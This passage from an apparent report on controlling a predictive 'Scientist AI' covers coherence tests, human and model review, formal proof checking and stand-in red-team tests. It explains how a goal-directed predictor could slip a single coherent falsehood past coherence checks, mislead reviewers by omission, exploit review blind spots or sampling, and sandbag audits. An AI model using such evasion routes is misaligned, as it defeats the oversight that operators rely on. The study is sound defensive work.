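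The test requires someone to find out who was guilty without relying on the verdict, and the second forecaster can reveal only what it knows. A positive result does not prove that the predictor has a goal, since it may just be bad at reading witness statements.

### Human forecasters as a yardstick

People are an obvious choice for the second forecaster because they don't share the predictor's training. On short-term questions about world events, the best human forecasters and the best AI systems now perform about equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in a Metaculus comparison. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in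 spring 2026.

Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar tie on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that result. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters and bases its view partly on a small sample of its own client work. But it notes that Metaculus asks only short-term questions, which limits what anyone can conclude about forecasts for the next decade.

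Human forecasters and the predictor can have the same average score while drawing on different information. Auditors can check whether, among events the predictor rated equally, the human forecasts distinguish those that happened from those that didn't, as in the test on the 600 defendants. If they do, people had useful information that the predictor's answers left out.

This check becomes weaker as predictors improve. A predictor that could forecast far better than people would still tie with the best of them if it revealed only as much as they know. Only other AI systems could then expose the missing information, and they would need to be trained separately so that they didn't omit the same things. A tie with human forecasters is therefore reassuring only if operators have other evidence that the predictor is no more capable than its scores suggest.

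### Checking answers against one another

To test coherence, auditors ask several related questions and check the answers against a rule. These tests don't need outcomes, so auditors can apply them to events decades away.

| Test | Rule | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 70% that a pump will fail, 40% that it won't |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same answer | 20% that a bridge "will close", 35% that it "will shut" |
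| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most P(A) | 10% for a strike, 15% for a strike and a fuel shortage |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 50% for a storm, 40% for a power cut if there is one, 30% for both |

The scaffold should send each question separately. A stateless predictor then cannot look up its first answer and adjust the second to match.

Anyone who bets at incoherent odds can lose money whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster uses the pump figures as prices, paying 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the pump fails and 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the forecaster spends $1.10 to receive $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of forecasts allows no Dutch book exactly when a single probability distribution could have produced them all.

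*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) turns this theorem into a measure of incoherence. In one example, a model gives a 40% chance that a share's return will fall in one range and 38.33% for the next range, but 81.67% for the two ranges together. The first two figures add up to only 78.33%. A bettor who spreads a total stake of $1 evenly over three bets against these odds gains about 1.1 cents whatever the return turns out to be. That gain also measures how far the forecasts are from coherence, since moving each of them by about 1.1 percentage points would reconcile them. This measure requires a fixed total stake. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) instead treats a Dutch book as a yes-or-no result, because a bettor with no limit can increase the gain by raising the stakes.

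Forecasts can also conflict over time. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 50% chance now, but expects to give it 60% on average after tonight's pressure reading. The difference, D, is 0.1. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows that a bettor could be certain of taking up to D/(1 + D) of the forecaster's money, which is about 9% here.

A sure loss proves that at least one of the forecasts is wrong, but not which one. Forecasts can also be wrong without producing a sure loss. For example, Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

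### What the tests have found in language models

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) built 380 forecasting questions with 1,220 variants. They tested negation on 175 pairs of questions and paraphrase on 104 questions with three rewordings each. They also asked for quantities that can only move one way, such as the men's 100-metre record in successive years, and tested conditional probabilities with Bayes' rule. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong above 0.2. A negation violation is strong if the probabilities of a question and its negation add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

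GPT-4, then a leading model, had strong violations in 11% of the negation tests, 12.5% of the paraphrase tests, 16% of the one-way tests and 59% of the Bayes' rule tests. The last figure is not directly comparable with the others because the Bayes' rule score is a square root, so a gap of only 0.04 between the two sides of the equation counts as strong.

Fluri and colleagues then instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering. Strong negation failures fell to 3%, but paraphrase failures rose to 17% and Bayes' rule failures to 69%, so the model's forecasts did not become more coherent overall.

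Consistency checks also found errors in a chess program that plays far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns should not change the program's evaluation, but in 0.09% of 200,000 positions the evaluation changed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. A targeted search found up to nine times more of the largest errors than random sampling. Highly capable systems can therefore have rare, serious inconsistencies that a random sample of the query log would probably miss.

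*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) extended the method to ten tests and compared the results with forecasting accuracy. Models that did better on the conditional probability test also made better forecasts. The correlation between violations and Brier scores was 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For negation, it was 0.60 on the platform questions but −0.36 on the news questions, so passing the negation test was a poor guide to accuracy.

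Paleka and colleagues also adjusted a model's forecasts automatically to make them more coherent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the tests used for the adjustment but did not reliably improve on other tests or become more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass the negation and paraphrase tests. A predictor trained on such tests may become good mainly at passing them, so operators should keep some tests out of training and vary them.

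Newer models are more coherent, but coherence also depends heavily on the question. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on forecasts of share returns. The guaranteed gain from betting against them ranged from 0.2% of the stake for the most coherent model to 20% for the least. Their Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Adding irrelevant details to a question could increase incoherence tenfold. Questions that linked two shares or several days also increased it, which is a concern for scientific predictions that combine many uncertain steps.

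*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports the most relevant test for Scientist AI. In LawZero's design, the predictor can answer a question directly or average over possible explanations, and both methods should give the same answer. Potash checked whether seven frontier models already had this property without special training. For example, a model saw a news source's track record and estimated how likely a claim was to be true. In separate queries, it estimated how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the claim was to be true if the source was careful and if it was careless.

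The two routes differed by an average of 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than two percentage points. The other five models averaged between 0.15 and 0.37. For some models, such as GLM 5.3, most of the disagreement came from sensitivity to wording, which averaging several answers would reduce. For others, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, much of it persisted however Potash phrased the question. Models that produced longer reasoning were no more coherent.

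These gaps are small for everyday use but large for a guardrail. In the earlier logging example, the scaffold withheld an answer if the answer added 0.1 to the log-odds of harm. With an inconsistency of 0.08 or 0.12, whether the scaffold released the answer could depend on which route the predictor took. A predictor trained for coherence might do much better, but its operators would need to measure that.

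Potash also found that incoherence is a useful warning of inaccuracy. Within each model, answers with large gaps between the two routes had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as answers with small gaps. This is partly because two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. The scaffold could ask important questions both ways and send any large disagreement to a person. This would catch many honest mistakes, even on questions that nobody can score yet.

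### Whether coherence makes deception costly

Bengio and colleagues argue that the constraints making their predictor accurate also make coordinated deception difficult, because a false risk estimate has to agree with the answers to paraphrases of the question and with everything the estimate implies. They suggest testing finished predictors with contradictions, logical implications, and pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask what is true or what somebody claimed.

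This argument is strong when a falsehood affects something people can measure. Suppose a dam can fail only if its foundation is cracked. The evidence supports a 10% chance of a crack and a 50% chance of failure if there is one, so the risk of failure is 5%. A goal-directed predictor could report a 0.5% risk instead and remain coherent by lowering the chance of a crack to 1%.

That change would affect other forecasts. If water seeps through 80% of cracked foundations and 5% of sound ones, the evidence supports a 12.5% chance of seepage, but the predictor would have to report about 6% to remain coherent. If it did this for many similar dams, inspecting about 94 of them would give odds of 20 to 1 against its figures. Inspectors could therefore detect a falsehood about a rare disaster without waiting for any dam to fail.

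The predictor could instead report the correct 10% chance of a crack but understate the chance that a cracked dam fails, giving 5% rather than 50%. The reported risk of failure would again be 0.5%, and every forecast about cracks and seepage would be accurate. Inspectors would find nothing wrong, because only the survival or failure of a cracked dam could test the false figure. If no dam of this design has ever cracked, there would be no outcome to score it against.

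The predictor would also pass every coherence test. All its answers would come from a single probability distribution with one wrong number in it, and by de Finetti's theorem such answers allow no Dutch book. Asking the questions in separate queries would not reveal the error, because every copy of the predictor would use the same wrong number.

Training on Bengio and colleagues' objective could still prevent this, because the objective penalizes any departure from the posterior, even a coherent one. But operators cannot directly check whether it has, so the protection depends on the argument that training rarely produces dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a hidden process in the network might give generally coherent explanations while manipulating the answers that matter for safety.

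Coherence checks can still help locate the assumptions that need independent evidence. Operators can ask the predictor to break an important risk estimate into steps, check that the steps' probabilities multiply to the total, and mark any step whose consequences nobody can measure. For the dam, that step is the chance that a cracked foundation gives way. Engineers could estimate it with a scale model or a conventional structural simulation, and use the predictor's figure only if it agrees with theirs.

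## Reviewing explanations and proposals, and where review stops working

An engineer who compares the predictor's figure with their own estimate is doing a simple form of review, in which someone other than the predictor judges an answer before anyone acts on it. Explanations and proposals depend on review more than probabilities do, because they often can't be scored against an outcome or checked against rules of coherence, and a proposal made up entirely of true statements can still be a bad idea.

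Bengio and colleagues allow a Scientist AI to return its intermediate statements along with its numerical answer, so reviewers may have both to check.

### A procedure for review

Suppose a water company asks which coating it should use inside its pipes, and the predictor recommends a new one with a two-page explanation. The company could review the answer in four steps:

1. Sort it by the worst that could follow. A bad coating could poison a town, so this answer gets a full review, while a forecast of next week's water demand gets only an occasional check. Fixed rules should do the sorting, because a goal-directed predictor could present a dangerous proposal as routine.
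2. Check the sources and calculations. A reviewer opens every study that the explanation cites, and ordinary code repeats the arithmetic.
3. Reproduce the result. A chemist who hasn't seen the recommendation compares the coatings using the original data, and a laboratory measures what each one releases into the water.
4. Escalate any disagreement. If the chemist and the predictor differ and nobody can explain why, the decision goes to someone with the authority to refuse, and the company keeps using the old coating in the meantime.

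Checking sources can expose a false statement but not an omission. If the explanation leaves out a study in which the coating failed in acidic water, all its citations will still be accurate. The chemist is more likely to notice the omission because they start from the data rather than the predictor's selection.

Code can also check whether the released number follows from the explanation. If the predictor averaged over intermediate statements, the scaffold can recompute the average from their probabilities, but it cannot check how the network arrived at each probability. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the visible reasoning of frontier models is becoming less informative about how they reach their answers.

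### How many errors people find

Scientific journals have long relied on expert review, and several experiments have measured how well it finds errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* to one of two kinds of training or to a control group, then gave them papers containing planted errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, each of the three papers contained nine major and five minor errors, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. On average, they found between 2.6 and about 3 of the nine major errors, or roughly 30%.

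A journal reviewer can stop after finding enough problems to recommend rejection, so people who had to check every claim might find more errors. But researchers planted these errors to study reviewers, and errors from a system trying to get past reviewers might be harder to find.

Training may slightly improve reviewers' detection of errors, according to a review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The studies covered 722 reviewers and 491 manuscripts. The review also found that emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference to how complete the published reports are. An operator who wants every proposal to list the evidence against it should therefore not rely on reminders. The scaffold can reject any proposal that leaves that part blank, although it can't check whether the list is complete.

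Adding reviewers helps more if they miss different errors. If each has a 30% chance of spotting a given error, independently of the others, three reviewers have a 66% chance of catching it and nine have a 96% chance. In practice, some errors are harder to spot than others, so a subtle one could get past all nine.

### How AI advice changes the reviewer's judgement

Unlike the *BMJ* reviewers, who read papers by other people, someone reviewing a predictor's answer reads advice from a system that is usually right. This adds the problem of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it.

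*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

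An error rate of 12 in 40 is high, and the radiologists were not treating real patients. But they had only ten correct suggestions on which to build trust, while a goal-directed predictor might give thousands of correct answers before its first deliberate false one.

Teaching people about AI does not remove the effect either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included critically evaluating AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

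Physicians given error-free recommendations chose the correct top diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for physicians given flawed recommendations in three of the six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both received good advice, the gap on the other three was about 29 percentage points. The trial was small, but participants were free to ignore the AI and had recently learned why that might be necessary.

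Automation bias may be strongest where a predictor would be most useful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In one study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice made diagnoses less accurate than they were without advice.

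One remedy is to have reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the predictor's. The company's chemist does this in the third step above. A reviewer who has already ranked the coatings has to explain any change of mind, and operators can see from the record how often the predictor's answer was the reason. This takes longer than reading a recommendation and agreeing with it, so operators may have to reserve it for the most important answers.

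### The critique of human oversight

Many governments require a person to oversee automated decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that use facial recognition.

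Green argues that policies calling for human oversight of algorithms rest on an untested assumption, and that most research suggests people cannot reliably perform this oversight. The policies may even do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and shifting the blame for bad results onto junior staff. Green proposes that agencies first be required to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. They could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval.

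Green's evidence concerns people such as judges and social workers who oversee ordinary algorithms, but the argument applies at least as strongly to a predictor. Requiring an engineer to approve every answer does not establish how much protection the review provides. Anyone who counts review as a control should be able to state what share of bad answers the reviewers recognise, for the relevant kind of question and under normal working conditions.

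### Other models as reviewers

AI reviewers can read every answer and all its sources in full. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 of the errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

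A goal-directed predictor could mislead a reviewer by omission. For example, it could leave out the study on acidic water without writing anything false. A reviewer who sees only the explanation has nothing to compare it with, so it would help to have the reviewing model search for evidence against the proposal before it reads the predictor's explanation.

Detection rates were much lower in *ProReviewer* (2026), which tested several automated reviewers on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best reviewer, built on a small model, reported 27% of the errors. Some of the missed errors appeared in the system's working log but not in its final review, so operators should keep these logs and have someone read them. Litvak used stronger models and different errors, so the two results are hard to compare. Neither rate necessarily applies to a predictor's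 proposals.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, which matter a great deal when bad answers are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are bad, and a reviewing model flags 71% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones. It flags about 507 answers, only seven of which are bad. People who check these flags will find that nearly all of them are mistaken, and may start to dismiss them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a better design for such tests, in which the systems review a clean copy of each paper as well as copies with subtle, clear and blatant errors.

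A reviewer that shares the predictor's training may also miss the same errors. Operators can measure part of this overlap by planting errors. Suppose one model misses 29 of 100 planted errors and another misses 40. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 12 of the same errors. If they both miss 25, the second reviewer adds much less than its own score suggests.

Testing a reviewer with planted errors cannot reveal whether it shares a hidden goal with the predictor. If both came from the same base model and acquired the same goal from it, the reviewer could find ordinary mistakes as well as any other system and still approve false answers that served the goal. For important proposals, at least one reviewer should therefore be a person or a separately trained model.

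### How much a random sample catches

Few operators can afford a full review of every answer, so they may review a random sample. Suppose a harmful plan needs n bad answers, the operators review a share s of all answers, and they recognise a bad answer with probability r when they review it. If these events are independent, the probability that every bad answer gets through is

(1 − sr)ⁿ.

| Share reviewed | Bad answers recognised | Plan needs 1 bad answer | Plan needs 10 | Plan needs 60 |
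|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 95% | 60% | 5% |
| 5% | 71% | 96% | 70% | 11% |
| 5% | 30% | 98.5% | 86% | 40% |
| 20% | 30% | 94% | 54% | 2% |
| 100% | 30% | 70% | 3% | Almost 0% |

The last three columns give the chance that the plan escapes detection. The recognition rates of 71% and 30% are those of Litvak's best system and the *BMJ* reviewers, respectively. Reviewing a 5% sample is a reasonable defence against a plan that needs 60 bad answers if reviewers recognise nearly all the bad answers they see, but it offers almost no protection against a plan that needs only one.

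Operators can deal with this by reviewing every answer that could do serious harm by itself. Suppose they have 10,000 answers and time to review 500, and 200 of the answers could each do serious harm. After reviewing all 200, they can sample 300 of the other 9,800, or about 3%. If reviewers recognize every bad answer they see, a plan that needs 10 bad answers from this larger group would escape 73% of the time, up from 60% when all 500 are sampled at random. That seems worthwhile, because reviewers would now always see part of any plan that needs even one of the 200. The scaffold should draw the sample after the predictor has answered, so that the predictor's answers can't depend on which ones people will review.

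The formula also assumes that one recognised answer is enough to stop the plan, but reviewers may correct it as an ordinary mistake without investigating further. If 1% of answers contain honest errors, a sample of 500 will include about five, and a deliberate error would look much the same. After finding a serious error, operators should therefore search the query log for related answers and review all of them.

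Independence is the most doubtful assumption. A recognition rate of 30% could mean that reviewers have a 30% chance of recognising each bad answer, or that they always recognise three kinds of error out of ten and never the other seven. In the second case, a goal-directed predictor could make only the seven kinds of error they miss, and its plan would go undetected even if people reviewed every answer.

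### The capability ceiling

As predictors improve, more of their possible errors may be ones that reviewers never recognise. The capability ceiling of a form of review is the level of predictor ability above which that review no longer limits harm.

The ceiling depends on the task and on how many bad answers it would take to do damage. If operators review everything and want a plan to go undetected at most 5% of the time, they need to recognise at least 26% of bad answers when the plan needs ten of them, and at least 95% when it needs only one. Reviewers as good as those at the *BMJ* would just meet the 26% requirement and fall far short of 95%.

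An example from theoretical physics shows how review changes as the system improves. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research problems with answers that were hard to guess but easy to check. A typical problem would take a world expert a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring areas much longer. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 made some mistakes that an expert would have noticed at once, such as using formulas for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5 made subtler mistakes, in one case misjudging how fast an infinite series converges.

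GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. Chandra and colleagues had first marked several of its correct answers as wrong, but when they consulted the experts again, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. A mismatch with an expert's answer was therefore no longer good evidence that the model had made a mistake.

It is reasonable for reviewers to defer to a predictor that is more accurate than they are. Suppose a predictor answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a reviewer answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 23% of questions, and the predictor is right in 83% of those disagreements. Always using the reviewer's answer would therefore make the results worse, but a reviewer who always defers provides no protection. Disagreements can still be useful if they prompt a measurement or a new calculation that doesn't rely on the predictor or the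 reviewer.

Judging an answer can also be easier than producing it. The physicists had made errors in their own solutions, but they could recognise and correct them once the model's answers led them to look again. Review can therefore remain useful for some time after a predictor becomes better than its reviewers. If the predictor is goal-directed, though, a persuasive false argument might lead an expert to "correct" a solution that was right, so someone should redo the disputed step without reading the predictor's argument.

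*PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out that a matching number does not by itself show that the argument behind it is valid. This matters when people plan to reuse the argument, for example by applying a formula to a new material.

Different tasks suit different reviewers, and each kind of review has its own ceiling:

| What needs review | Suitable reviewer | Where review stops working |
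|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Ordinary code | At false inputs, which code will process without complaint |
| Citations | A model to search, a person to read | At evidence that neither of them finds |
| A physical design | A laboratory or test rig | At faults that the tests do not provoke |
| A new theory | Several experts who first work alone | At errors too subtle for any of them |
| A mathematical proof | A formal checker | At a formal statement that people misunderstand |

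A six-month laboratory test of the pipe coating would catch a product that releases lead immediately but miss one that breaks down after ten years. A predictor of modest ability could not deliberately choose a coating that passes the test and fails later, but one that understood the chemistry better than the laboratory does might be able to. The test stops protecting against such a choice once the predictor can identify what the test will miss.

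### Why formal checking can escape the ceiling

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a computer can check each one against fixed rules, without understanding why the proof works. A cleverer or longer proof may take more computing time to check, but it is not harder to judge, so the checker can be far less capable than the system that wrote the proof.

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several separate checkers accepted the proof.

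The computing took only hours. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that one independently written checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. By comparison, an expert might spend a day on one of the physics problems and still get it wrong.

People still have to understand what the proof proves. The mathematics blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a two-line formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns whole numbers greater than zero, but the formal version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it.

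A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because a valid proof of it can exist. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026. In about 38 cases, according to Xena, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary in the paper.

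The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to trust because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. Other statements are much harder to read. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem in algebra, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state the result. Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. If a predictor writes both the proof and the statement, it could prove something weaker than its users think, so people should write the statement themselves or take it from a vetted library.

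The checker can also contain bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which raised the worry that a system might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. Breitner had not seen any AI do this without being asked, but built a checker called con-leche in response, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

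de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that con-leche could still go wrong because of a bug in the software that compiles and runs it. Lean therefore also includes a version in another programming language, which is very unlikely to have the same bug. The Riemann proof passed both. This is the same principle as using separately trained reviewers, but here people can examine the checkers' code and know how they differ.

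Another advantage of formal checking is that nobody has to read a goal-directed predictor's proof. The scaffold can run the checkers in isolation and tell the user only whether the proof passed, so the user receives one bit of information and no explanation that could persuade them. Compiling a Lean file can run other code on the machine, so the operators should do as the Lean and Mathlib communities did and run independent checkers on an exported copy of the proof that cannot execute anything. Users who want to learn from the proof's ideas would still have to read it or an explanation of it.

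Most questions for a predictor cannot be fully stated in formal terms. In the dam example, a checker could confirm the multiplication but not the probabilities being multiplied. For the water company, a proof could establish that the control software never opens two particular valves at once. Engineers would still have to check that the valves open and close as the software directs, and no proof could replace the laboratory's tests of the coating.

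## Testing the controls with stand-ins for a goal-directed predictor

Isolation, rounding, auditing and review all limit what an answer can do, but nobody can calculate their combined effect in advance. Operators can measure it with a stand-in, a person or model that plays a goal-directed predictor. They give the stand-in a hidden goal and have it answer questions with all the controls in place. They then measure how much it influences people's decisions, how often the controls detect it, and how many honest answers the controls wrongly flag.

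### A test with four groups

Suppose a dam authority collects 800 old case files in which the evidence supported strengthening the dam. It divides them at random into four groups of 200. Engineers decide what to do in each case, but nobody carries out the decisions. The stand-in's hidden goal is to leave dams as they are.

| What the engineers receive | Dams they would strengthen | Answers flagged |
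|---|---|---|
| Honest answers, with controls | 90% | 5% |
| The stand-in's answers, with controls | 75% | 30% |
| The stand-in's answers, without controls | 40% | None |
| No answers | 80% | None |

With the controls in place, the share of dams strengthened is 15 percentage points lower with the stand-in than with honest answers (95% confidence interval about 8 to 22 points). Without the controls, the share is 50 points lower, so the controls prevent 35 points of that drop.

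The test is of little use without the group that had no controls. If the engineers had strengthened 90% of the dams even in that group, the stand-in would have been too weak to test the controls. The group without answers shows whether people would be better off with no predictor at all. Here the difference is 5 points, which could easily be chance with 200 files in each group.

Engineers can't get the honest answers by trusting the predictor, because it might itself be goal-directed. For old cases, they can first check the answers against the full record.

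### What the reviewers know, and when the test ends

Reviewers should not know which answers come from the stand-in. Even knowing that a test is under way can change how they work. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, studied managers who based decisions on market prices that other people might have manipulated. The managers underused the prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion also led to worse decisions when nobody had manipulated anything.

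Engineers who expect sabotage may catch more false answers than usual, but also reject more good ones. One solution is to tell staff that tests happen from time to time and hide one of the stand-in's answers among every 50 ordinary ones, with someone ready to stop any decision based on the stand-in's answer. At that rate, collecting 300 of the stand-in's answers would take 15,300 answers in total.

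The testers also need to set the number of trials and define a failure before they start. Suppose a stand-in beats the controls in 1% of trials, and the testers keep going until they have 300 trials in a row without a failure. They will reach 300 after about 1,900 trials on average, even though the controls never improved. If they repair the controls after a failure, they should restart the count and use new stand-ins, because the repair may work only against the old ones.

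### People paid to mislead

Human experts are the most obvious stand-ins, and economists have run similar experiments for other reasons. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked whether disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest protects the person taking the advice. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results. The experiment involved 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers could examine each jar closely, while estimators saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away.

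The researchers paid estimators to guess accurately how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average. They paid some advisers according to how accurate the estimator's answer was and others according to how high it was. They told some estimators whose advisers profited from high answers about this incentive, in a note in large type.

| What the adviser's pay depended on | Average advice | Average estimate | Average size of error |
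|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict gave an average answer within two cents of the truth, but their individual errors were the largest. Their estimates were 28% higher than those of people who received honest advice. Students tended to underestimate the jars, so the biased advice happened to push the average toward the truth. A tester who compared only the average decision with the truth would have concluded that the bias was harmless.

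Disclosure made estimators somewhat more sceptical, reducing the share of the advisers' added exaggeration that carried through to the estimates from about 71% to about 51%. But the advisers exaggerated roughly twice as much when their conflict was disclosed, which more than cancelled the benefit. In a follow-up with 261 people and detailed information about house prices, average advice rose from about $204,000 with honest incentives to $236,000 with a hidden conflict and $255,000 with a disclosed one. Estimators discounted the advice more than in the original study, but disclosure had a similar effect on earnings.

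*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain and colleagues, 2011) examines two possible reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may feel that a warning gives them moral permission to mislead, which might not apply to a predictor. They may also expect people to discount their advice and exaggerate to compensate. A goal-directed predictor could do the same, so a stand-in should know about the controls and be free to adapt to them.

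Warnings may not help reviewers much. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low before estimating quantities such as the US population. Telling them that its source wanted to push their answer up or down made no significant difference. Other experiments have found that disclosure works, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. Similarly, a stand-in whose falsehoods are too obvious would make the controls look more effective than they are.

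### Manipulated markets

In a prediction market, people bet on whether something will happen, and observers read the price as a probability. A trader who wants to mislead those observers closely resembles a goal-directed predictor. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, describe a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter in which an asset would pay one of three amounts. Half of the traders knew one amount that it would not pay, and half knew the other, so their combined information identified the right one. Some traders earned extra if the median price was high. The other traders knew the direction of this bias and allowed for it, and the manipulation failed.

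Those manipulators had weak incentives, because they lost money on bad trades and each could leave the expensive trades to the others. Deck and colleagues tested much stronger manipulators, who knew the true outcome, had plenty of cash and earned money only when forecasters watching the market invested in the wrong outcome. They did mislead the forecasters. The study ran only one session for each condition, so the result may partly reflect the particular traders, but it is a good reason not to trust a control that has been tested only against weakly motivated stand-ins.

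Even a manipulator without a strategy can have lasting effects. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed bets at random in 817 live markets on Manifold. They pushed the price up by 5 percentage points in some markets, down by 5 in others, and left a control group alone. The initial 10-point gap between the first two groups was still about 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 after 60 days.

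In an earlier racetrack experiment, the effect of large bets vanished within about 20 minutes, but the experimenter cancelled those bets after about 12. Tests of a predictor's controls should likewise follow decisions long enough to see whether people correct them. Markets were harder to manipulate when another platform forecast the same event, which supports comparing a predictor with an independent forecaster.

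Rasooly and Rozzi calculated that they needed 849 markets for a 90% chance of detecting a 3-point gap after one week. A dam authority with 200 files in each group would probably miss an effect that small.

### Models trained with a concealed aim

A language model can give far more answers than a paid expert and may know more about the subject. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automatic system that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed.

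Operators can usually search their own predictor's training data for clues to a hidden goal. But a goal that arose by accident might leave none, because nobody would have written examples to teach it.

Investigators did much worse in a later audit that included harmless models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that hide their abilities during evaluations. A predictor that did this could appear to be below its reviewers' capability ceiling. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

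A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart and classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one underperforming model and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it found the one it had missed but still got only two of the five right, the same score it would have got by accusing every model.

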